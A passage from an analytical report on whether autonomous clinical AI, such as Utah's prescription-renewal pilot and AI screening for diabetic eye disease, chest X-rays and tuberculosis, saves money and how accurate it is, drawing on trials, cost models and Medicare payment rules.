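Small differences in risk matter because ending review saves little per renewal. Suppose a typical serious injury results in a hospital stay costing $15,000. If ending most review leads to three more such stays in every 10,000 renewals, they add $4.50 to the cost of each renewal, which cancels the saving. That figure excludes the patients' suffering and lost earnings.

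Pilots of the size Utah has planned cannot rule out that harm would cancel the $4.50 saved per renewal. Even after 1,000 renewals without an injury, the true injury rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, which would cost $45 per renewal, ten times the saving. It would take about 10,000 renewals without such an injury to show that harm is unlikely to cancel the saving. The second phase of Doctronic's pilot covers only 1,000 patients. Nonalgorithmic describes both early phases as applying to each group of medicines separately, which would raise the total, but each group has its own risks.

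Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello, who points out that patients who no longer see a physician for renewals lose an opportunity for preventive care. A doctor who sees a patient about her cholesterol tablets may also measure her blood pressure or notice that she is overdue for a cancer screening. The patients who lose this opportunity are those who would otherwise have made a visit, and they also account for nearly all the savings. Part of the $80 is therefore the price of care that they no longer get.

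### What eye-screening studies have measured

The best direct evidence on productivity comes from screening for diabetic eye disease. A camera photographs the retina, and the AI gives a result while the patient is still in the clinic. Abramoff and colleagues tested such a system at a Bangladeshi eye clinic by randomizing 105 clinic days. On 51 days, patients the AI cleared could go home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, the clinic did not use the AI's diagnosis and everyone saw a specialist.

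The AI examined 494 people on the days when its results counted, and 331 of them did not need to see anyone else. Completed appointments per specialist hour rose from 1.14 to 1.59 (about 40%) for all patients with diabetes, and from 3.36 to 4.05 (about 21%) for all the clinic's patients.

These rates include the 331 people the specialists never saw. Without them, the specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour on both kinds of day. The AI added capacity by dealing with patients on its own, which is what Bergman means by substitution. The patients it passed on were also more complex than the usual mix, so a service's escalated cases are likely to cost more than an average visit.

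The result may not carry over to an American clinic. The trial involved three specialists at one site, and Abramoff founded Digital Diagnostics, which makes the AI. Patients waited without appointments, so the next person took each free place at once. In the United States, only emergency departments see patients this way, according to *Why healthcare productivity impacts health equity*, an article about the trial's design. In a clinic with booked appointments, the gain depends on whether somebody adds slots to the schedule. More examinations did not lead to more treatment in the trial. The clinic scheduled 0.61 eye treatments a day with the AI and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

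The trial measured productivity but not cost. As a rough estimate, the 331 patients would have taken about 99 specialist hours at the pace of the control days. At the American specialist salary Paragon cites, those hours would cost about $18,800, or $38 for each of the 494 AI examinations. The AI would save money only if the software, camera and operator together cost less than $38 per examination. That limit would be lower where specialists earn less.

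Studies that do measure cost mostly use models. A typical model simulates a group of patients moving between states of health year by year, and adds up their costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Two models of rural China produce very different results.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of AI screening per person, compared with no screening | $180 | $5,211 |
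| QALYs gained per person | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Cost per QALY | $1,108 | $15,595 |
| Screening by ophthalmologists, compared with AI | Cost more, achieved less | Cost $2,070 more, achieved 0.31 QALYs less |

*The efficacy of artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening* and *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* both report the first model, which follows patients for 35 years. *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* reports the second. AI screening was good value in both models, since even $15,595 is well below the Chinese threshold of $30,224 used in the second. However, AI screening lowered spending only compared with sending ophthalmologists, and raised it compared with doing nothing.

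The second model's comparison with ophthalmologists also looks odd. If AI screening gains 0.33 QALYs and screening by ophthalmologists gains 0.31 fewer, then ophthalmologists add only 0.02, which is almost no benefit to patients. More accurate reading of photographs could hardly explain such a gap. The model may assume that far fewer people would attend screening by an ophthalmologist, in which case the AI's advantage is mostly convenience.

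In a Norwegian study that counted costs directly, screening 33 minority women with diabetes at a single event cost about $273 per patient when ophthalmologists graded the images and about $131 when an AI system did. The study covered one round of screening and assumed equal results, because the AI and the doctors agreed almost perfectly. It was too small to show how often the AI misses serious disease or what those misses would later cost.

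*Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 economic analyses that compared AI with human graders. Methods varied widely, and only 39% of the studies followed standard reporting guidelines. The reviewers wanted real data on how many patients see an ophthalmologist after a positive result, since detecting the disease saves no sight unless the patient is treated.

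*Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* concludes that the evidence generally supports AI screening for diabetic eye disease but is more mixed for glaucoma and macular degeneration. It adds that AI saves money particularly in semi-autonomous workflows, where people still do part of the work. This finding weakens the case against human review, and the cost of false alarms explains it. In Bangladesh the AI cleared 84% of healthy patients, so it would wrongly flag 144 out of 900 of them. If each referral costs $100, those false alarms cost $14,400. A human grader who checked every flagged image, at $5 each, could prevent many of them for little more than $1,000.

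### How much of the cost of missed medicines renewals could recover

Supporters of the Utah pilot also point to a much larger saving. Doctronic's proposal puts the direct health costs of Americans not taking their medicines at $100 billion to $300 billion a year, citing a 2017 article from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the state's news release, Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz put the cost at "over $100 billion" and said easier renewals would directly affect it.

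A renewal service could not recover most of that money. People also stop taking medicines because they forget, feel well, dislike the side effects or cannot afford them, and a new prescription solves none of these problems. Even the 30% that Matt Pavelle blames on friction includes affordability. If a third of that 30% comes from prescriptions that have run out, and an AI available across the country prevents a fifth of those lapses, it would recover 2% of the total, or $2 billion to $6 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of the service. The one-third and one-fifth shares are guesses, but even an AI that removed all the friction Pavelle describes would leave 70% of the problem.

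Utah's commerce department notes that renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity, according to Medical Economics. That figure does not measure how many missed doses slow renewals cause.

The $100–300 billion may also overstate what better adherence would save. People who skip their tablets often differ in other ways from people who take them, such as how much they drink or whether they keep appointments. In some drug trials, patients who took a placebo faithfully did better than those who skipped doses. Some of the extra cost of treating patients who skip tablets would therefore remain even if they started taking them.

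Even so, a modest effect on adherence could justify the service. With 10% review, the AI costs $8.42 more than a three-minute renewal in the illustrative figures. Preventing one $15,000 hospital stay in about every 1,800 renewals would cover the difference. That effect is plausible for heart or blood-pressure drugs but unlikely for allergy tablets, so combined results from a formulary that includes both will obscure where the service helps.

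About three months after the pilot launched, Utah wrote on its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to add economic and public health outcomes later. The benchmarks in the signed agreement include approval rates, agreement with doctors, patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, but none of them shows whether patients went on to take the tablets. To find that out, Utah would need to compare pharmacy records for Doctronic's users with those of similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way.

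## Finding out whether patients and payers would spend less

A service that costs less per case lowers total spending only if the saving reaches patients or insurers as a lower price and use does not grow enough to cancel it. Nobody appears to have measured a drop in total spending from autonomous care. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), which grew out of a May workshop with insurers, health systems and developers, calls the real-world evidence on clinical AI limited. For now, anyone judging a proposal has to reason from how Americans pay for care.

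### Why the price may not fall

Most American health care is fee-for-service, meaning an insurer pays a set rate for each visit or procedure. If the insurer pays $100 for a visit and AI cuts the clinic's cost from $80 to $30, the clinic keeps the extra $50.

The rate falls only if somebody renegotiates it, and clinics have no reason to do so. Kev Coleman, who runs the Paragon Health Institute's work on health AI, makes this point in *Could the VA Be the Key to Lowering the Cost* (2025). The institute also expects clinicians to oppose lower rates, especially if colleagues who don't use AI would keep the old ones. Patients put little pressure on prices because they usually pay the same fixed fee at any clinic in their insurer's network.

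Coleman thinks clinics are more likely to ask for higher rates to cover the technology. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, already pays separate fees for some uses of AI. In January 2026 it began paying physicians just over $1,000 for using AI to analyse plaque in a patient's coronary arteries, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). An autonomous service could add a fee in the same way if the patient still sees her doctor, although the plaque analysis isn't itself autonomous care.

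AI can also raise the bill for the same care. Word & Brown's *Healthcare Costs Poised To Jump 9% In 2027* (2026) describes a report by the consultancy PwC on software that helps clinics record diagnoses in more detail, which can qualify them for higher payments. In that report, 70% of health plans ranked providers' AI tools among their top three cost drivers, though insurers have an interest in blaming providers. The tools are administrative, but a company running an autonomous clinical service could use them too.

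### What happens when more people use it

Doctors' time limits how many visits they can bill for, and using software instead removes that limit. Someone who would not give up an afternoon to have a mild rash examined may well send a photograph from home, and some of those photographs will lead to tests or appointments.

In this illustration, AI halves the price of a consultation, and the number of consultations rises from 1,000 to 2,200. One consultation in ten leads to a $200 follow-up, both before and after the price falls.

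| | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a consultation | $100 | $50 |
| Consultations | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Spending on consultations | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Spending on follow-up | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| **Total** | **$120,000** | **$154,000** |

Total spending rises by 28%. Use would have to grow by about 71% before spending rose, or by a third if the AI is more cautious than a doctor and sends one patient in five for follow-up. If follow-up costs are left out, use would have to more than double.

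Some of the extra consultations will go to people who needed care and were not getting it. If those consultations prevented three $15,000 hospital stays, the savings would exceed the additional $34,000 spent. But a company that promises savings has to show that its service prevents such stays, because many of the new users may have had rashes that would have cleared up anyway.

Medicare bases its rates largely on human time and skill. Amol Navathe of the University of Pennsylvania, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, also warned in an interview with Penn LDI that applying such rates to services AI performs alone may lead to overspending and overuse.

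Navathe compares AI with prescription drugs. Once a company has developed a drug, each tablet is cheap to make, but the company charges as much as buyers will pay. An AI service that costs pennies to run could be priced just as high. Insurers restrain drug use by making patients pay part of the price, and they could do the same with AI. But AI can change after an insurer has agreed on a price, so Navathe wants regulators to require evidence that it meaningfully improves care.

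### What Medicare pays for autonomous eye screening

American clinics bill for services using CPT codes, which the American Medical Association maintains. Code 92229 covers a retinal photograph that software analyses without a clinician reading it. The code's history shows that the usual payment formula fits autonomous care badly.

Medicare gives each service a number of relative value units, which reflect the clinician's work, the practice's expenses and liability insurance. It multiplies these units by a dollar amount, the conversion factor, to set the payment. The law firm WSGR explains that the formula produces a low payment for an autonomous service because the service requires little or no work from a clinician.

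An AMA committee recommended counting a $25 fee for each use of the eye-screening software. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, declined, and in 2021 it left its regional contractors to set the price. In 2022 it set a national rate of about $45 using the value of the billing code for modifying a contact lens, so the rate is not based on what the software costs or how much sight it saves.

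CMS finalised the 2027 fee schedule on 4 November 2026. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the conversion factor for most doctors will fall from about $33.40 to $32.63. If code 92229 still carries the roughly 1.36 units it had in 2022, Medicare's payment will drop from about $45 to $44, before adjustments for local costs. The cut applies across the fee schedule and is unrelated to the price of the software.

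If the software costs a clinic $25 per use, the $44 rate leaves about $19 for the camera, the operator and the room. A clinic that screens ten people a week would have less than $10,000 a year to cover all three, which may deter small practices. CMS would have to publish how many clinics bill the code, and how many of the patients they flag go on to see an eye doctor, before anyone could judge uptake, because the rate alone is not evidence of it.

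Whether the code saves Medicare money depends on what those patients would have done otherwise. Suppose an eye doctor's examination costs $120 and the AI flags 30 of every 100 people. Screening all 100 with the AI and examining the 30 costs about $8,000. If all 100 would otherwise have gone to the eye doctor, Medicare saves $4,000. If only half would have gone, Medicare spends $2,000 more, and 50 people who would have had no screening get it. The extra $2,000 may be well spent, but Medicare saves money in this case only if early treatment later avoids larger bills.

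In July 2026, CMS proposed a payment category called "software as a medical service" for 36 hospital outpatient codes, including AI retinal analysis, and proposed moving 21 of them to interim rates for new technology. Hospitals would receive a separate payment for each of these services, without the discount that can apply when they perform several procedures together. This would make AI easier to bill for, but hospitals would still earn more by using it more often.

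The Health Tech Investment Act, a bill in Congress, could keep prices high. It would base Medicare's hospital payments for AI services on costs that manufacturers report, then bar CMS from moving a service to a different payment group for at least five years, although software often gets much cheaper to run in that time.

### Paying for results

Medicare has also started paying for outcomes. Its ACCESS model, which began in July 2026 and is due to run for ten years, covers chronic conditions, including heart and metabolic disease, joint and muscle problems, and mental illness. A participating organisation receives half its payment up front and the rest only if patients reach set results. Organisations can choose how far to rely on people or software, and PHTI says the model's low payment rates give them a strong reason to automate.

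More than 150 organisations have joined, and insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to align with a similar structure by 2028. The rates, which Axios reports were much lower than the industry expected, may have deterred others.

A participant in ACCESS cannot collect other Medicare payments for the patients it enrols, so it cannot earn more by booking extra visits. This rule also keeps out most ordinary clinics, which depend on billing for the rest of a patient's care. The patient's other doctors can still bill for their own visits, so Medicare will save money only if patients make fewer of those visits or stay healthier.

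Outcome payments can also reward improvement that would have happened anyway. People tend to join a blood-pressure programme after a high reading, and the next reading is often lower by chance. A company could collect the second half of its payment for that fall. PHTI recommends judging AI against what patients would have achieved without it, which requires a comparison group as well as a target. Even with one, outcome payments suit a single measurable condition much better than general primary care, where a patient may have five illnesses and several doctors.

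Another option is capitation, a fixed payment per patient regardless of how much care they use. It removes the reward for extra visits, but providers may still be slow to replace people with software. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts reward them for keeping patients' total costs down. Only a third had adopted digital tools for opioid addiction, and that third used them alongside ordinary care.

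PHTI's participants also suggested starting with rates high enough to attract developers and lowering them as use grows. This would pass falling software costs on to payers if regulators lowered the rates, but companies that depended on the higher rates would lobby against the cuts.

### Cicero's mandate, Paragon's pilot and cash prices

The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* treats lack of payment as the main problem. Its model bill would license AI services and direct a state's insurance commissioner to make private insurers recognise them as providers. Each service would also get a State Provider Identifier, a billing number that would let state-funded programmes pay it without waiting for CMS.

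These measures would help companies find customers, but they do nothing to hold down price or volume. Cicero says the bill would turn AI into "a billable service", which is what PHTI fears under fee-for-service. The bill does encourage contracts that pay for outcomes, which could restrain spending if insurers and companies used them. Its reach is limited, though, because a state cannot tell Medicare what to cover, and state insurance mandates generally do not bind large employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

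Paragon has a better plan for finding out whether AI saves money. In *Accelerating the Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a response to the federal health department, Coleman and Blase propose a pilot whose only aim is to deliver care at 80% of the current cost without lowering quality. They warn that without such a target, AI will probably become "one more incremental expense". This is a considerable concession from Paragon, the leading advocate of autonomous care on grounds of cost.

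Coleman would run this kind of project in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves 9.1 million people at 1,380 facilities. It provides care and pays for it, so it keeps any savings. He would also rule out secondary goals, so that managers who missed the savings target could not claim success on another goal.

The pilot could show that AI makes care cheaper to provide, but not that ordinary insurers would pay less, because the conflict of interest that Coleman wants to avoid would remain outside the veterans' system. Many veterans also have Medicare or private insurance. If some of them disliked the AI and went to outside doctors, the veterans' system would appear to save money while total spending stayed the same or rose. The pilot would therefore have to count those outside bills.

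A patient who pays the full price in cash, without using insurance, has a reason to skip a consultation she doesn't need, and she can compare companies. The nationwide competition that Paragon hopes for could help most where one hospital system dominates. Doctronic's cash price of $4 for a renewal saves money for someone who would otherwise pay $30 towards a visit, but it costs $4 more for someone whose own doctor renews the prescription for free.

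Patients have less reason to limit their use under a monthly fee, such as Nolla's, because each extra question costs them nothing. Some people will also keep paying after their skin has cleared. Insurers don't pay the fee, but they may still have to pay for the drugs and any follow-up care. Cicero calls cash-only models unsustainable, and they do shut out people who cannot afford them.

For a cheap, optional service such as acne treatment, charging patients a cash price is probably the safest way to limit total spending. For high blood pressure, an outcome payment with no separate billing looks better, because the patients who need treatment most may be the least willing or able to pay.

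### What the projections say

Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) reported a projection from PitchBook, a company that sells data to investors. PitchBook expects AI to add a total of $5.9 trillion to American medical costs by the late 2030s, because easier access will lead to more diagnoses and more demand for treatment. The United States spent $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024, so the increase is roughly one extra year of spending spread over more than a decade.

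In their original analysis, *AI Will Deliver Care to Billions and Break the System* (2026), Wright, Zercher and colleagues expect higher use of care to strain budgets for five to seven years. Cumulative spending stays above their baseline through 2040, even in the scenarios where AI takes over clinical work most aggressively. They expect lower payments for administration to cover part of the gap until insurers adopt outcome-based payment. The $5.9 trillion figure depends on assumptions about how much more care people will use, and nobody has yet observed such an increase at that scale.

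Other forecasts disagree about whether AI will raise or lower spending. *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs* (Kocher, Zhao and Duffy) also predicts higher spending in the short to medium term under fee-for-service, though it presents its argument as a thought exercise. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024) estimates that by 2044 AI could increase the annual federal deficit by 1.63% of GDP or reduce it by 0.82%, depending on how it changes death rates, the price of care and the demand for it. For instance, people who live longer use more years of care, which adds to government spending but is not a good reason to reject the technology.

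PHTI cites a 2023 National Bureau of Economic Research study which estimated that AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year, or about 4–7% of 2024 spending, but adds that health systems may keep the gains. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told Axios that AI is clearly increasing administrative spending but that "on the clinical side, it could go either way", and the evidence supports no firmer conclusion.

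### What a study would have to measure

A convincing study would offer an autonomous service to some people and not to others, preferably by lottery, and follow everyone's spending for at least a year. It would count AI fees, visits, tests, drugs and hospital stays, whether the patient or an insurer paid. It should compare everyone offered the service with everyone not offered it, because people who choose to use it may be younger or healthier than those who don't.

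Utah's pilots are too small to show whether patients and payers would spend less. Medical spending varies enormously from person to person because a few patients have very large hospital bills. If spending averaged $8,000 a year with a standard deviation of $20,000, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change, roughly 17 times the number of requests Doctronic's pilot received in its first nine months.

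A smaller study could count only the visits, tests and hospital stays for the condition being treated, because these vary less than total health care use. It could show whether AI renewals replace appointments or add to them. But it could miss other costs, such as treating a cancer that a doctor would have noticed at an appointment the patient no longer had.

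## Weighing the evidence on systems that do one narrow task

Low cost does not justify a service that misses patients who need care. Some software already works without a clinician checking each case, so there is evidence from real patients about how often it makes mistakes. Most of these systems analyze an image to answer one question, such as whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye doctor. Automated insulin pumps adjust the treatment themselves.

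### The first autonomous eye test

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before the patient notices anything. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect this damage from photographs without a clinician reading them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

The evidence came from a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Existing clinic staff photographed participants' eyes after four hours of training. The software checked the photographs for disease that was more than mild, the stage at which guidelines advise evaluation by a specialist.

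The researchers compared the software's answers with a reference standard, the best available account of who had the disease. For this standard, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and scanned the layers of the retina, and expert graders in Wisconsin assessed the results. The comparison was demanding because the graders saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did.

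Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. With so few diseased patients, the true sensitivity could be as low as 82%. The software caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and most of the 25 it missed were at an earlier stage. An almost identical version reached 97% sensitivity on a set of laboratory images, about ten points higher than in the clinics.

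Another 33 people got no result because their photographs were too poor to analyze, even after retakes and, where needed, drops to widen the pupil. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would have missed 35 people instead of 25.

Paragon's benchmark is the average clinician. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged against the same grading scale. Those doctors saw different patients, and Abràmoff is not a neutral source because he founded the company that makes the system. Still, the gap between their results and the system's is large enough to suggest that the system beats many eye doctors at this one task.

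An eye doctor also looks for diseases that the software wasn't designed to detect. The software did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can precede macular degeneration. A patient who hears that her eye test was clear may not know that it didn't check for these diseases.

### What the percentages mean for 10,000 people

The number of mistakes depends on how common the disease is. The trial deliberately included extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. Among the other 500 participants with complete results, 97 (about 19%) had more than mild disease. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people with readable photographs, first at a prevalence of 20% and then at 5%. The lower figure might suit a clinic whose patients have had diabetes for only a few years.

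| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,744 | 436 |
| Missed | 256 | 64 |
| Needless referrals | 744 | 884 |
| Share of flagged people who have the disease | 70% | 33% |

When 20% of patients have the disease, about one in 29 of those the software clears has it. When 5% of patients have the disease, that falls to about one in 136, but the share of referrals that are needless rises to two in three.

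The clinics would have to photograph about 10,400 people to get 10,000 readable results. The 400 or so without a result also need a referral, because about 120 of them would have the disease if they resemble the people without a result in the trial. That is nearly half as many cases as the software misses.

Patients whose disease is missed should get another chance at detection, because the instruction for a clear result on the maker's page, Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*, is to retest in 12 months. If the misses are random, a second test would find the disease in all but about 33 of the 256 missed patients, but many more would be missed again if the same feature of a patient's eye hides the disease every time. A trial that tests each person once cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

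### How eye screening performs outside the trial

At a German diabetes hospital, IDx-DR often gave no result. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 875 inpatients in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not get pictures from 10.5% of the patients, and the software could not analyse the pictures from another 26.1%. Only 63.4% received a grade, compared with 96.1% in the American trial.

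The study's rules explain much of the difference. Staff did not use drops to widen the pupil, and they could not retake a picture after the software rejected it. Hunfeld and colleagues chose these rules to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor. Practice also mattered. On one medical student's first day, the software could not analyse 46.9% of the image sets. This fell to zero by the fourth day, but rose to 18.8% after a gap of more than six months.

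The patients without a result tended to be those who most needed one. They were about 15 years older on average than patients who got one, and often had small pupils or cataracts. Staff failed to get pictures from 37% of the 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye. Any accuracy figure that leaves out unreadable cases will therefore overstate how well the system works.

When the software did give a grade, it matched the ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of patients, overstated the disease in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%. Some of these errors may not matter in practice, because the German version uses four grades, and confusing no disease with mild disease need not change the patient's next step in care. Only two patients with severe disease received too low a grade. The researchers still concluded that a physician should continue to supervise the system, mainly because of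 the false alarms.

A much larger English study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, compared competing products on the same images. Eight of the 25 invited manufacturers took part. IDx-DR's maker was invited but did not. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran each system on images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London and compared the results with the final human grades. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%.

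The most sensitive system, from NEC, also flagged 69.5% of the people who did not need referral. MONA.health's system flagged only 13.5% of them, but it caught 84.2% of those who did need referral. In every 10,000 visits with readable images, about 1,250 people needed referral. NEC's system would miss about 16 of them and flag about 6,080 others needlessly, while MONA.health's would miss about 200 and flag about 1,180 needlessly.

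NEC's false alarms might be tolerable in England, where the plan is for human graders to check every flagged image. If each flag led straight to a hospital appointment, the false alarms would overwhelm eye clinics. A regulator therefore needs to know who handles flagged cases next before choosing between these systems.

All eight systems detected at least 95.8% of cases of the most advanced disease, and Rudnicka and colleagues found little variation between ethnic groups at that stage. Differences between patient groups were larger for all referable disease combined. MONA detected 90% of cases in people under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over, while DRISTi detected 91% in white patients and 84% in Black patients. Human graders also did worse with older patients.

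Smaller studies give a similarly mixed picture:

- In a Brussels diabetes clinic, Berrada and Crenier found a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 98.7%, but their main analysis included only 353 of the 405 patients screened.
- The DAIRET system missed no referable case among 1,051 patients in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, published in October 2026. Only 25 patients had such disease, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%.
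- At an Indian public health centre, a system found 78.9% of referable disease but only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that threatens sight, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*.

Accuracy also depends on the camera. A system called LuxIA had a sensitivity of about 97% on images from one manufacturer's camera and 83% on images from another's. A clinic that buys software tested on a different camera from its own should check it on its own patients before relying on it.

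Trials of newer products have reported better results than those of IDx-DR. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* gives EyeArt a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 88%. In the English study, EyeArt's sensitivity was 98.2%, but it flagged 39.8% of the people who did not need referral, partly because the researchers counted a flag for any sign of disease. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, published in June 2026, notes that there is no generally accepted threshold for how accurate a system needs to be.

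### Whether flagged patients get treated

In *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Galindez, Wang and colleagues reviewed the records of 225 patients screened with LumineticsCore at a New Orleans hospital. They judged the system reliable, but 29.8% of the patients with a positive result did not attend their eye appointment.

At that rate, about 520 of the 1,744 people correctly flagged in the worked example at 20% prevalence would never reach an eye doctor, twice as many as the software missed. Helping patients get to the clinic might therefore prevent more blindness than improving the algorithm would.

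Patients may be more likely to attend a referral if they get their result immediately. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of diabetic eye disease, 51.5% of patients attended their referral after an immediate AI result, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. Almost half the patients who got an immediate result still did not attend. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, pooled studies of follow-up attendance and also found that it was higher with AI.

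Participants in the PHTI workshop wanted evidence on the whole workflow, including the devices and the people, not only on the model. None of the accuracy studies meets that standard, because they stop at the diagnosis. Early treatment protects sight, so a sensitive test should help. To measure how much, researchers would have to follow screened and unscreened patients for years and count how many lost vision.

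### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Chest X-ray software picks out clearly normal films so that no radiologist has to read them. A radiologist reads all the others, including uncertain cases, so a false alarm only leads to a reading that would have happened without the software. The serious error is calling a film normal when it shows, for example, an early lung cancer, because the patient goes home reassured and usually has no further X-ray planned.

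A large clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses one such product, Oxipit's ChestLink, for routine health checks on employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Elsewhere, most researchers compare the software's verdicts with radiologists' reports without letting the verdicts affect patients.

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial of this kind at five NHS hospital sites for a year, reported in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. Annalise's software assessed 63,083 films and classified 12,422 as normal. Its sensitivity for abnormal films was 97% and its specificity was 35%. Expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses, a rate the researchers give as 0.05%.

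That rate is a share of all the films, including the 50,661 that radiologists would still have read. The rate among the films that would have gone unread is 0.25%, or one in 400, and this is the rate that matters to a patient whose film no radiologist sees. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives 15 significant misses among the 9,821 films that ChestLink called normal, in a study of 82,761 films from Birmingham.

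The largest prospective study took place in Moscow. Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* reports that the software classified 54.8% of 575,549 screening films as normal. Vasilev also led a review of 11 such studies, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), which also includes a very large Indian study.

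| Study | Share of all films called normal | Misses | Misses per 10,000 films called normal | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five NHS sites | 20% | 31 | 25 | 97% |
| Birmingham | 12% | 15 | 15 | Not reported |
| Moscow | 55% | 290 | 9 | 99.9% |
| India | 99.8% | 1,011 | 10 | 66.7% |

The NHS and Birmingham rows include only clinically significant misses, while the Indian row includes every abnormal film the software called normal. The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal films, but because only three films in 1,000 were abnormal, its error rate among the films it called normal is about the same as Moscow's. A regulator should therefore ask for the sensitivity as well as the share of "normal" results that were wrong.

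The review's Moscow figures show no false positives among more than 315,000 normal films, which is hard to believe of any screening test. The researchers may have counted every film that went to a radiologist as correctly sorted. This would not hide dangerous misses, but it would make the specificity of 100% meaningless.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and only two of the 11 studies were prospective. They suggest having two different AI products read each film and sending it to a radiologist if either detects an abnormality. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors, but that would require the two products never to miss the same abnormality. Storey and colleagues found that most misses involved subtle or overlapping lesions, which are likely to be hard for both products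 to detect.

Radiologists miss abnormalities too. In one Danish study in the review, the software caught 99.1% of abnormal films, while the hospitals' own reports caught 72.3%. The misses may differ in severity, though. Another Danish study, described by the radiology society RSNA, covered 1,961 patients at four hospitals. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the human reports, it missed critical findings in 2.2% of abnormal films, compared with 1.1% for the reports. At a sensitivity of about 95% or more, it missed critical findings no more often than the reports did. So a system can match doctors on sensitivity and still do more harm, which can be detected only by also grading how serious its misses are.

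### Tuberculosis screening where there is no radiologist

Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have nobody to read the X-rays, so without software they often go unread. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software as an alternative to human readers when programmes screen people aged 15 and over. The software gives each X-ray a score, and anyone who scores above the programme's threshold has a sputum test to confirm whether they have the disease.

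A false alarm therefore leads to one unnecessary sputum test, while a missed patient may stay ill for months and infect other people, so programmes usually set the threshold low. If the software cannot score a film, staff can retake it or go straight to the sputum test, so this system has a better fallback than most.

A study in Dhaka, Bangladesh, tested five products on chest X-rays from almost 24,000 people. Everyone also had a sputum test, so the researchers could count the cases the software would have missed. All five products did better than the local radiologists. When set to find 90% of cases, only two products cleared at least 70% of the people without tuberculosis, the WHO's minimum target for this kind of test. The products did worse with older people and those who had had tuberculosis before, because old scars can look like active disease.

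A threshold that works in Dhaka may therefore fail in a country with an older population. Each programme has to set its own threshold and recheck it when the manufacturer updates the software.

The number of films read also matters. At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, software that sorted 1.3 million films into normal and abnormal missed 749 of the 19,632 abnormal ones, according to the review by Vasilev and colleagues. Its sensitivity was 96.2%, but hundreds of people still had an abnormality that nobody followed up.

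### Skin lesions in the NHS

In England, family doctors refer far more people with suspicious moles and spots than dermatologists can see quickly. At some hospitals, staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens and Skin Analytics' DERM software assesses it. If DERM classes the lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing the photograph. In 2025, NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, supported using DERM this way for three years while the NHS collects more evidence.

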